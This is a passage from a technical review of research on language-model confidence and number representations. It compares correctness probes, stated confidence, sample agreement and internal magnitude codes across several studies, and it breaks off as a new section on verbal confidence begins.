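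| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Correctness probe | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Stated-confidence probe | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The explanation of tides has a low token probability because there are many ways to word it. The model keeps answering Sydney across samples because its mistake is stable. The correctness probe gives Sydney a lower reading because the model often got similar questions wrong in the probe's training data. A researcher who relies on sampling would conclude that the model accurately reported an inflated estimate, while one who relies on the correctness probe would conclude that it had a lower estimate and overstated it.

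### Why a correctness probe looks calibrated

The second conclusion is risky because a correctness probe gets its calibration from its training. Let $z_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Fitting the probe means minimising the loss:

$$L = -\sum_i \bigl[z_i \ln p_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the constant $b$ is zero, which gives:

$$\sum_i (p_i - z_i) = 0$$

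The probe's average reading on its training questions therefore equals the model's accuracy on them, whatever the activations contain. Suppose the activations contain no information about correctness, and the model answers 60% of the questions correctly. The best possible probe then reads 60% for every answer, and its calibration error on similar questions is close to zero. If the model states 95% each time, it will appear to be overstating a well-calibrated internal estimate of 60%, even though it has no such estimate.

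The same problem affects models that do have an internal estimate. The invented model described earlier had a miscalibrated internal estimate and reported it faithfully, stating 85%, 95% and 99% for answers that were right 30%, 62% and 90% of the time. A probe fitted to right and wrong answers learns to map the internal values to about 30%, 62% and 90%, which makes the miscalibrated internal estimate look like a mapping distortion. So when a model states 95% and a correctness probe gives 60%, the probe's closeness to the true rate is almost no evidence that the model's own estimate is well calibrated.

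Researchers often draw the stronger conclusion anyway. Miao and Ungar write that models encode "well-calibrated accuracy information" that generation fails to bring out, and Sarfati and colleagues interpret their forecasting probe in a similar way. A fairer comparison would also fit the stated numbers to right and wrong answers. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) does this, fitting an increasing curve to stated confidence and to P(True) on the same training questions it uses for its probes.

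A probe trained on stated confidence has the opposite bias. It is trained to predict the stated number, so its output will tend to match that number and make every report look faithful. It may also detect the number the model is about to write rather than any estimate behind it.

Even a probe that ranks answers perfectly does not determine a scale for the magnitude. Three answers with scores of −0.85, 0.41 and 2.20 get readings of 30%, 60% and 90%. If a researcher doubled the scores and added 1, the readings would be 33%, 86% and almost 100%. The order, the AUROC and the activations would stay the same. The only reason to prefer the first readings is that they better fit the labels marking answers as right or wrong. Any increasing transformation of the magnitude is equally compatible with the ranking, as with dots on an internal number line. The same problem affects probes for the size of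 a number, which researchers usually fit to the true value.

Output probabilities also need to be calibrated against answers marked right or wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found that further training on human feedback made the probabilities a model gave to answer options look miscalibrated, and that adjusting a single constant, the temperature, mostly corrected this. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, treats P(True) as a probability of being right only after recalibrating it on marked answers.

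### Three measures on the same questions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether stated confidence, a probe and agreement among samples are interchangeable. They gave five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics. They fixed their main hypotheses and pass marks in advance. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained the probe to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether the semantic entropy of those answers would be above the median, rather than whether the model would answer correctly.

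Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three ways: as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a decision to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. If all three formats drew on one stable magnitude, they should rank the questions similarly. The researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60, but the correlations were 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the decision, and −0.07 between the number and the decision.

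A ceiling effect explains part of this, because 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate. It does not explain why the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90, since under the scoring rule answering gives a better expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. A gap between a probe and a stated number may therefore come from one wording of the prompt, and researchers need to try several wordings before they attribute the gap to the model.

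The correlation between raw stated confidence and the probe was only 0.09, but it rose to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated both signals against outcomes, separately for each model and question set. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the sets. Recalibration raises both signals on easy sets and lowers them on hard ones, so it can make them agree about which sets are hard even if they disagree about individual questions.

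To compare the recalibrated signals, the team used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Grouping answers by confidence splits it into three parts, apart from small rounding effects within the groups:

$$\text{Brier} \approx \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2 - \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{acc}_m-\bar a)^2 + \bar a(1-\bar a)$$

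Here $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy. The first part measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between low-confidence and high-confidence answers, so higher is better. The third depends only on how hard the questions are. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, and the models answered 28% of them correctly.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score (lower is better) |
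|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels) | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence stayed near the overall accuracy, which gave it the lowest calibration error but made it the worst of the three signals at picking out errors. Agreement among samples had twice the resolution of stated confidence. The ranking may not hold for other models, since the study covers one family of small models and the 842 questions come from only 10 of the 30 combinations of model and question set.

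### Does the probe read more than the question?

Kadavath and colleagues noticed early that a model trained to predict its own success might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a model's errors can be predicted from the question alone. They used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts, and trained a classifier on its output to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would get wrong. Without access to Llama, the classifier achieved an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 across six datasets. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, it scored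 0.83, while a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.89. When the test questions came from new subject areas, the classifier's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. Much of the probe's success on familiar subjects therefore came from recognising those in which Llama was weak. Its remaining lead of 0.12 suggests that the activations also contain information specific to the model.

Other baselines support the same conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that saw only the words in the question. At the earliest layer where the probe worked, it did not beat the classifier in 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, although it did at deeper layers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, but improved predictions of whether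 the model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points. This difference makes sense because the model's activations determine whether it refuses, so they must carry that information, while correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent whether its answer is correct.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe picked the right answer in 74% of 73 such pairs, against 52% for a baseline of token probabilities and question features. But in a second, larger set of pairs, the conclusion usually came later in the right answer than in the wrong one, and the probe's signal followed that timing, so the probe could have been detecting timing rather than correctness.

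Testing a probe in a new domain checks its calibration as well as its ranking. A probe that has only learned the error rates in its training data will probably be poorly calibrated elsewhere. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK), after training on trivia, could still partly rank arithmetic and programming questions but was poorly calibrated on them. Ranking can get worse too. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, another set of factual questions, even after the training had removed some shortcuts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports substantial drops for every method it tested. Good calibration in a new domain, without refitting, is therefore much better evidence for a sound internal estimate than good calibration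 on more questions of the same kind.

Some checks guard against misleading results. Activations have thousands of entries, so a probe can fit a few hundred random labels perfectly. Researchers should shuffle the labels, retrain the probe, and confirm that its accuracy on held-out questions falls to chance. Reading or steering along random directions gives a baseline for comparison. Ghosh and colleagues also applied their probe to the embedding of the last prompt token, before any layer had processed the question. A probe should perform at chance there, so they dropped a test in which it scored 0.63.

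The labels can be systematically wrong. Cacioli's automatic scorer marked 53% of one model's correct answers wrong, and 26% of another's, mainly because it rejected right answers inside longer sentences. When four models were ranked by how informative their token probabilities were, correcting the scorer moved one from first to third. A probe trained on the original labels could have learned to detect long answers.

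### Information present and information used

If a probe passes all these checks, the activations contain information about correctness beyond what the question reveals, but the model may not use it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 when tested on logical structures absent from its training data.

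Most of this seemingly hidden knowledge had reached the model's output. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89 without any training. All 1,200 differences favored "yes" and were on average 4.6 standard deviations from the point where the answer would change. Moving that point by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the terms used for stated numbers, the problem was mainly a mapping distortion. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the probe outperformed the output scores by only about 0.01.

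Comparing a probe with output scores can show whether a cut-off is misplaced or information never reaches the output. If both are near chance, the probe has found no signal to explain. The comparison is harder when models write free text. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote its own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe.

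Causal experiments can show where a probe's information comes from. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce the confidence that a probe reads. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets, mostly of factual recall. For each training question, they sampled 32 answers and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the share that were right.

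In the first experiment, the researchers blanked out the subject of a question, such as a person's name, and then restored the original activations at one location at a time. If the answer and the confidence depend on the same parts of the model, each restoration should bring both back by the same proportion. Suppose blanking lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probe's reading from 0.8 to 0.2. A restoration that brings the probe's reading halfway back, to 0.5, should then also bring the answer's probability halfway back, to 0.5. This rule explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases.

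The team then switched off single components of each layer. The changes in the probe's reading matched the changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but typically explained only a third of the variation. Switching off random groups of components gave a similar result in all but one combination.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that the probe's readings depend largely on the components that produce the answer, and not on a separate mechanism for judging it. Some overlap was likely from the start, since the last layer also determines the next word, and switching off a component can damage the model's language in general. More importantly, the probe is not part of the model, and Teplica and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the information the probe reads when it states a confidence level. Testing this requires changing the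 magnitude inside the model and checking whether the stated number changes too.

### Anchoring the scale in choices

A model's choices under stakes can put the magnitude on a scale without labels for right and wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and abstaining earns $t$. A model that estimates its chance of being right as $p$ expects $p$ points from answering, so it should answer only if $p$ is greater than $t$. If it answers when $t$ is 0.5 and abstains when $t$ is 0.75, the estimate behind its choices is between 0.5 and 0.75. If that estimate is inflated, it would stay inflated on this scale, whereas a correctness probe would hide the inflation.

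The method works only if the model follows the rule. Moon tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold $t$ of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the rate (−0.8 points). Without it, raising the threshold lowered abstention, and on up to 40% of the questions, one version made combinations of choices that no fixed estimate could produce, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

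Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was right, so they didn't need to estimate it themselves. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold, scoring 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly. Since these models failed to apply the rule even when given the probability, we cannot infer their internal estimates from their abstentions.

Larger models may be more suitable. Moon cites an experiment in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored better by never answering. A model's choices may also depend on something other than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was correct. Before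 researchers derive a scale from a model's choices, they should supply the probabilities themselves and check that the choices change at the right thresholds.

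## Comparing stated quantities with internal codes for size

Number size is easier to test than confidence because researchers know the correct value in advance. They can measure how much an internal code differs from that value without first collecting a record of the model's right and wrong answers.

Studies of numbers in language models compare different quantities, so their results can seem to conflict when they do not. Suppose a model reads a series of measurements and predicts the next one. A probe on its activations reads 48, the model writes 45, and the next measurement is 50. The internal code differs from the true value by 2 and from the model's answer by 3. If the model answers the same question a hundred times, most of its answers might fall between 40 and 55, and a probe might predict that spread too. That would compare the internal code with the model's own range of answers,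 without using the true value.

### Five accounts of the internal code

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, argue that models place numbers on a compressed line, much like Fechner's logarithmic scale. They had six models copy numbers from groups near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and saved the activations just before each copy. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, to give each number a single position. If $\bar f(i)$ is the average position of the group near $10^i$, the spacing between groups is roughly:

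$$\bar f(i+1)-\bar f(i) \approx \alpha\,\beta^{\,i}$$

$\beta$ would be 10 on an evenly spaced line, because each gap is ten times the last, and 1 on a logarithmic line. The six models had values from 0.54 to 1.33.

The result depends heavily on the method. AlQuabeh and colleagues also used partial least squares, which finds a direction that varies with the numbers' true values. In Mistral 7B, this changed $\beta$ from 1.05 to 14.9, with a standard deviation of 8.3. They prefer PCA, which uses the direction of greatest variation, because a method fitted to the true values tends to stretch the scale to match them, as a correctness probe does with confidence. But the direction of greatest variation may not represent size. In Pythia 2.8B, random letter strings of the same lengths as the numerals formed a line almost as well ordered as the one for numbers and just as compressed. Part of the number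 line may therefore encode length.

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) is compatible with a logarithmic number line, despite its title. Zhu, Dai and Sui trained linear probes on addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, and their readings correlated closely with the true values. "Linearly" in the title means that a weighted sum of the model's activations recovers this logarithm. The readings were far too imprecise for exact addition, since fewer than half were within 1% of the true number at any layer.

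Zhu and colleagues then changed the activations. Adding the probe's direction at six middle layers of Mistral 7B made its answers larger in up to 73% of cases, so the answers depend to some extent on this direction. Another experiment suggested that the model encodes digits separately. When they replaced the activations at the 5 in 5,678 with those from a 9, the model's answer to 5,678 + 1,234 changed from 6,912 to 10,912, which is the sum of 9,678 and 1,234.

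Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give the fullest case for separate digits. They trained probes to place each digit $t$ on a circle, where 9 is next to 0:

$$t \mapsto \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

These probes read every digit correctly for 91% of new numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed whole numbers up to 2,000 on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time. This comparison puts the whole-number probe at a disadvantage, because neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart on its circle, while neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart. A reading that is off by 5 degrees would still give the right digit, but would miss the whole number by about 28. The results for other bases are better evidence for base 10, because probes for most of them, including 9 and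 11, had similar tolerances but seldom exceeded 20% accuracy.

The models' mistakes also look like misread digits. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, it was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831. Random noise in a code for size would produce mostly near misses. Levy and Geva also rotated the internal code for one digit by half a circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model wrote the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, although about half of its answers were close. The digit code affects the output, but other codes may affect it too.

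In a related account, models represent numbers as combinations of waves. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers identifies the last digit, and one that repeats every 100 adds information about the last two. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a probe designed for waves decodes number embeddings almost perfectly in several models, but that OLMo 2 32B does not fit the pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds waves throughout the layers of many models and links their precision to accuracy in arithmetic. Linear probes can miss such a code because a straight scale from 0 to 9 cannot fit digits arranged in a circle. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes did poorly at recovering a model's answers to three-digit problems, while other probes recovered them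 accurately.

The last account comes from Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025). In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, they asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures: the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and the number of character changes needed to turn one numeral into the other. By the second measure, 200 is closer to 100 than to 199. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, character changes alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Telling the models to treat the numerals as integers reduced the influence of character changes but did not remove it. Ratings are stated numbers, so this blend could have arisen in the response mapping. But probes on Llama 3.1 8B found both kinds of distance in its activations, so the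 response mapping is less likely to be the whole explanation.

One set of activations can satisfy all five accounts. Imagine a model that represents a number $n$ with just three entries:

$$h(n)=\left(3\ln n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right)$$

PCA on the numbers from 1 to 1,000 would pick out the first entry, which varies most, and show a logarithmic line. A linear probe would recover the logarithm perfectly. A circular probe would read the last digit from the other two entries, which also form a wave. The distances between these lists would mix size with spelling. For example, 200 would be 0.15 from 210 but 0.62 from 199. A researcher who finds one of these codes therefore has not ruled out the others, and still has to show which one the model uses to answer.

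### Testing for Weber's law inside a model

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) combined four tests from psychophysics and neuroscience. The main models were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both trained to follow instructions. Cacioli gave them 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. The hypotheses and pass marks were registered in advance.

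The first test, representational similarity analysis, needs no probe. Cacioli averaged each number's activations over five sentences, measured how far apart the averages were for all 325 pairs of numbers, and compared the results with the differences between the numbers and between their logarithms. Cacioli did the same for durations and distances. Across two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 layers, logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in all 96 combinations, with rank correlations from 0.68 to 0.96. By this measure, the internal code systematically compresses large values.

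Curves other than an exact logarithm could also explain the result. For durations, a power law fitted better than the logarithm at 9 of Llama's 16 layers and 4 of Mistral's, and Cacioli acknowledges that other smooth compressions would give similar correlations. The result is also not evidence against the digit and wave accounts. The logarithm of a number explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances, compared with 8% to 15% for the count of digits. But 16 of the 17 multi-digit numbers end in zero, so the test could hardly have detected a code for the last digit. Cacioli had planned to look for waves only if the simpler curves fitted badly, which they did not.

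The discrimination test, in which the models picked the larger of two quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", tests the step from internal code to answer. Llama was right 78.5% of the time and did better as the ratio between the quantities grew, as Weber's law predicts. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral was right 74.8% of the time, but the absolute difference between the quantities explained its answers better than the ratio did, and its Weber fraction was 0.53. Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, had a Weber fraction of 0.18 with an even wider confidence interval than Llama's.

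Llama's Weber fraction is more humanlike than its pattern of errors. With noise of about 0.2, the formula for comparing arrays of dots predicts 57% correct when one quantity is 5% larger, and almost 100% when it is three times as large. Llama scored 75% and 89%. Noise on a logarithmic scale can't explain both its high accuracy on the close pairs and its mistakes on the easy ones. A model that usually converts "three dozen" to 36 and compares the digits, but sometimes fails at the conversion or the answer format, would produce a flatter curve like this one.

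Both models performed at chance on durations and distances, scoring between 47% and 50%, even though their activations for these quantities were also logarithmically spaced. Cacioli concludes that orderly internal geometry does not guarantee correct answers. That is true in general, but the questions mixed units, so a model might have had to compare a year with 200 days. In a further check, activations for equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than those for unequal quantities in the same unit. So the models may not have had a common scale for time to use in answering. Some of the logarithmic pattern may even come from the unit words, since seconds, minutes and hours are in order of size. Cacioli had planned to repeat the analysis with a single unit if the check gave this result, but did not.

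When asked to choose between two numerals labelled A and B, Mistral scored exactly 50% because it favoured one position. Cacioli interprets this as a broken link between the model's internal code for numbers and its answers. But both models were almost always right on the plain numeral comparisons in the intervention test, so the link seems to work with at least one kind of prompt.

The precision test measured how the distance between neighbouring values changed as the values grew. The predicted trend appeared for numbers in Llama and for durations in both models, but not for distances or for numbers in Mistral, so the test failed the criterion set in advance. The measure is also hard to interpret because the gaps between neighbouring numbers ranged from 1 to 300. After Cacioli adjusted for the unequal gaps, precision was nearly constant, as expected from a logarithmic code.

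Finally, Cacioli changed the activations along a direction for magnitude and measured how much the models' choices shifted. The planned test failed because the comparisons were too easy for the choices to shift, so an exploratory version used the harder questions. At layer 5 of Llama, the change moved the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as changes along random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. Cacioli infers that early layers, but not later ones, use the magnitude for comparison. The contrast was much weaker in Mistral, where the ratios were 2.9 and 2.3.

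The direction is uncertain because Cacioli found it by fitting a probe with 4,096 weights to 26 magnitudes. A perfect fit was therefore possible at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted equally well. It is somewhat reassuring that the main direction of variation also followed the logarithm of magnitude. But a weak effect in later layers could mean that the probe found the wrong direction there, or that the model had already passed the value to a later token. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, changing the activations at the numerals affected Mistral's sums mostly before layer 14, while changing them at the last token affected the sums mostly after layer 20.

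### Number frequency and the compressed line

One explanation for the compression is that small numbers are more common in text. Under a theory called efficient coding, a system with limited capacity should give more room to values it meets often. In the simplest version, the slope of the code $f$ is proportional to how frequent each number is:

$$f'(n) \propto p(n)$$

If frequency falls as $1/n$, the code is logarithmic. Cacioli counted about six million integers from 1 to 1,000 in a public collection of web pages and found that frequency fell as $n^{-0.77}$, which Cacioli considered close enough to $1/n$ to expect a roughly logarithmic code. But applied exactly to $n^{-0.77}$, the formula gives a power law with an exponent of 0.23, which would make the step from 100 to 200 about 1.7 times as long as the step from 10 to 20. The exponent Cacioli fitted to the models was about 0.01, which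 makes those steps almost equal. Frequency may therefore explain the direction of the compression better than its amount.

Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the integers up to 10,000 in four collections of training text and measured $\beta$ in nine models trained on them. Models whose training text contained relatively more large numbers had less compressed number lines, and models with less compressed lines were better at comparing numbers. With only four collections, other differences between the texts or the models could explain these results. Training otherwise identical models on text with altered number frequencies would directly test whether those frequencies affect compression.

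### Comparing numbers in different notations

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether $5.7\times10^2$ or 580 is larger. They measured how far the models' internal codes for size differed from the numbers' true sizes and from the models' answers.

In Mistral 7B, linear probes trained to predict the logarithm of each number had a median error of about 2.3% on artificial questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. The 2.3% figure depends on training the probe on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation. A probe trained on only one notation did much worse on the other, so the two may not share a single internal scale.

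For the second gap, the researchers trained a probe to identify which number was larger and compared its output with the model's own answer. The first two columns below give the results for seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The other two give the accuracy of the models' answers after further training. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Probe | Answer | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with probe loss |
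|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

The probes were right at least 93% of the time, while the models' answers were right between 50% and 70%. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information about numbers than they can express in their answers.

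But Llama 2 and Mistral almost always named the second number, whatever its value. The prompt contained one worked example, whose correct answer was also the second number. When the researchers reversed the order of the numbers in the example, Llama 2 always named the first number instead. Mistral and one of the DeepSeek models also shifted toward the first number, but less strongly. Llama 2 was copying the position of the answer in the example, so its answer would be unfaithful as a report of an internal magnitude, and its accuracy of 50.8% is little evidence of whether it could have put its knowledge into words.

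Every model improved when given more examples, up to five, with the correct answer alternating between the two positions. The bias towards one position disappeared in Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. But the small models still answered at around chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other. So the original gap came partly from misunderstanding the task and partly from a real difficulty in comparing close numbers.

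The probes also had an advantage, because they learned from 8,000 marked comparisons. And a probe may do part of the work itself. Deciding whether $a$ is larger than $b$ only requires the sign of:

$$\ln a - \ln b$$

If the activations at the end of the question contain both logarithms, a linear probe can subtract one from the other even if the model never does. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence that the models do make the comparison. In four of the seven models, the comparison probe did much better on close pairs than reading the two magnitudes separately and comparing them. However, the probe may have done better simply because it was trained to separate larger from smaller.

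Fine-tuning showed how easily the models could learn to give the right answer. Training on the same kind of question raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. In a second version, the researchers also trained a probe together with the model and added a small part of the probe's loss to the usual one:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 0.02\,L_{\text{probe}}$$

This rewards the model both for writing the right answer and for making the comparison easy to read from its activations. Average accuracy rose to 94.8%, which removed 38% of the remaining errors. Mistral's errors fell by 84%, but Llama 2 hardly changed and Llama 3.1 became slightly worse.

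Both results are consistent with the idea that much of the original problem arose when the models turned the internal code into an answer. They do not establish what the models were doing before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes both the activations and the response. As Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge, they never altered the internal comparison while a model was answering, so they did not test whether the answer depends on it.

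### Estimating economic statistics

To answer questions about the world, a model has to recall or estimate quantities that are not in the prompt. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill of the Bank of England compared Llama 3 8B's written estimates for counties, regions and firms with estimates that a linear model made from its activations. They gave Llama unfinished sentences, such as one about the population of Orange County in 2019, and fitted the linear model to official figures. For the regional data, they tested the linear model on places outside the areas used to fit it. The table gives rank correlations with the true figures.

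| Statistic | Linear model on activations | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Share of mortgages 90 or more days overdue, US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Total assets, US firms | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US firms | 0.28 | 0.39 |

This comparison checks the linear model's estimates and the written answers against the true values, so it doesn't directly measure the gap between the internal code and the answer. The written answers were about as good as the linear model for well-known statistics, but much worse for most of the obscure ones. In the county statistics that Buckmann and colleagues plotted, the written answers for everything except population clustered on a few values, as they would if the model rounded coarsely. But rounding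 alone could not plausibly explain why, for one statistic, the correlation with the true values was 0.68 for the linear model and 0.03 for the written answers.

It is less clear that the language model had a better estimate and failed to write it. Its activations may contain general facts about a county, such as whether it is rural or poor, and the linear model may learn from the official figures how those facts relate to overdue mortgages. In that case, the linear model makes the estimate, using facts from the language model. The results for firms support this reading. For most statistics, activations from a prompt containing little more than the firm's name worked as well as those from a sentence asking for the statistic. For the regional data, asking for the statistic did help, so those activations seem to contain more specific information.

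Buckmann and colleagues also tried to predict each statistic without using any official figures for it. A network trained only on the other statistics usually did worse than the model's written answers, so the activations do not seem to have one scale that works for every quantity. When the researchers also trained the network on the written answers for the missing statistic, as rough labels, it beat those answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points of rank correlation. This is the study's best evidence that the activations contain information missing from the written answers, because the network was not trained on official figures for that statistic.

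Letting a model reason before it answers did not reliably close the gap with the linear model. QwQ 32B, which writes out its reasoning, did much better than the model it was built from on the three county statistics where that model was weakest, but it did not consistently do better on the others. The linear model still did better than both on most statistics.

### Predicting the spread of sampled answers

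A single written number doesn't show how much the model's answer would vary across attempts. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tested whether the activations already encode that variation before the model writes anything. They had Llama 2 7B predict the next value in each of several number series 100 times. They then trained probes on the activations at the end of each series to predict the mean, median and spread of those 100 answers.

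This model writes numbers one digit at a time, so 4, 42 and 4,200 all start with the same token. The probes therefore had two parts, one for the order of magnitude and one for the value within it. They identified the order of magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time. For series between −1 and 1, their mean squared error for the average answer was 0.006, compared with at least 0.035 for simple guesses such as the average of the series. An ordinary one-part probe had a clearly larger error, so a weak result from one type of probe does not show that the information is absent.

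The probes also predicted the spread of the model's answers well. Their 50% intervals contained 48% to 53% of the answers, and their 90% intervals contained about 91%. These figures measure calibration against the model's own output, so a probe can predict the spread perfectly even when the model is badly wrong. For example, the model's answers might all fall between 40 and 44 when the actual next value is 60.

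Piskorz and colleagues also compared the predictions with the true next value. The probe's estimate of the mean had a squared error of 0.0562, almost the same as the 0.0555 for the average of the 100 answers. So the probe reproduced the model's forecasts, including their errors. Buckmann and colleagues, by contrast, fitted their linear model to the true economic statistics, so it could outperform the written answers.

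Some of this success is unsurprising, because the same activations produce the first digit. The probes were also small neural networks, which could have computed a forecast themselves from information about the series in the activations. A network trained on the series alone to predict the model's answers would be a stronger baseline than simple averages.

The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar data. On real series, such as air passenger numbers, the probes' 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's answers when the probes had been trained on other series from the same collections. The figure fell to 82.1% for new collections, and to 67.7% for probes trained only on artificial series. If a probe's interval differs from the range a model states, the error could therefore be in the probe, unless researchers have first checked it against the model's repeated answers to the same kind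 of question.

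## Tracing how a stated confidence is produced

A probe can find a magnitude that the model doesn't use when it writes its rating. To find out where a rating comes from, researchers have to change the activations that precede it and see which changes alter the number. Experiments of this kind in 2026 have produced three explanations. The model may evaluate its answer and report the result, it may have a good estimate of its accuracy but fail to report it, or its rating may mainly reflect whether it is ready to stand by the answer.

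### When the model evaluates its answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran and colleagues compared two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. The model might compute it only when asked, by going back over the question and the answer, or it might compute it while processing the answer, store the result in its activations and retrieve it when asked.

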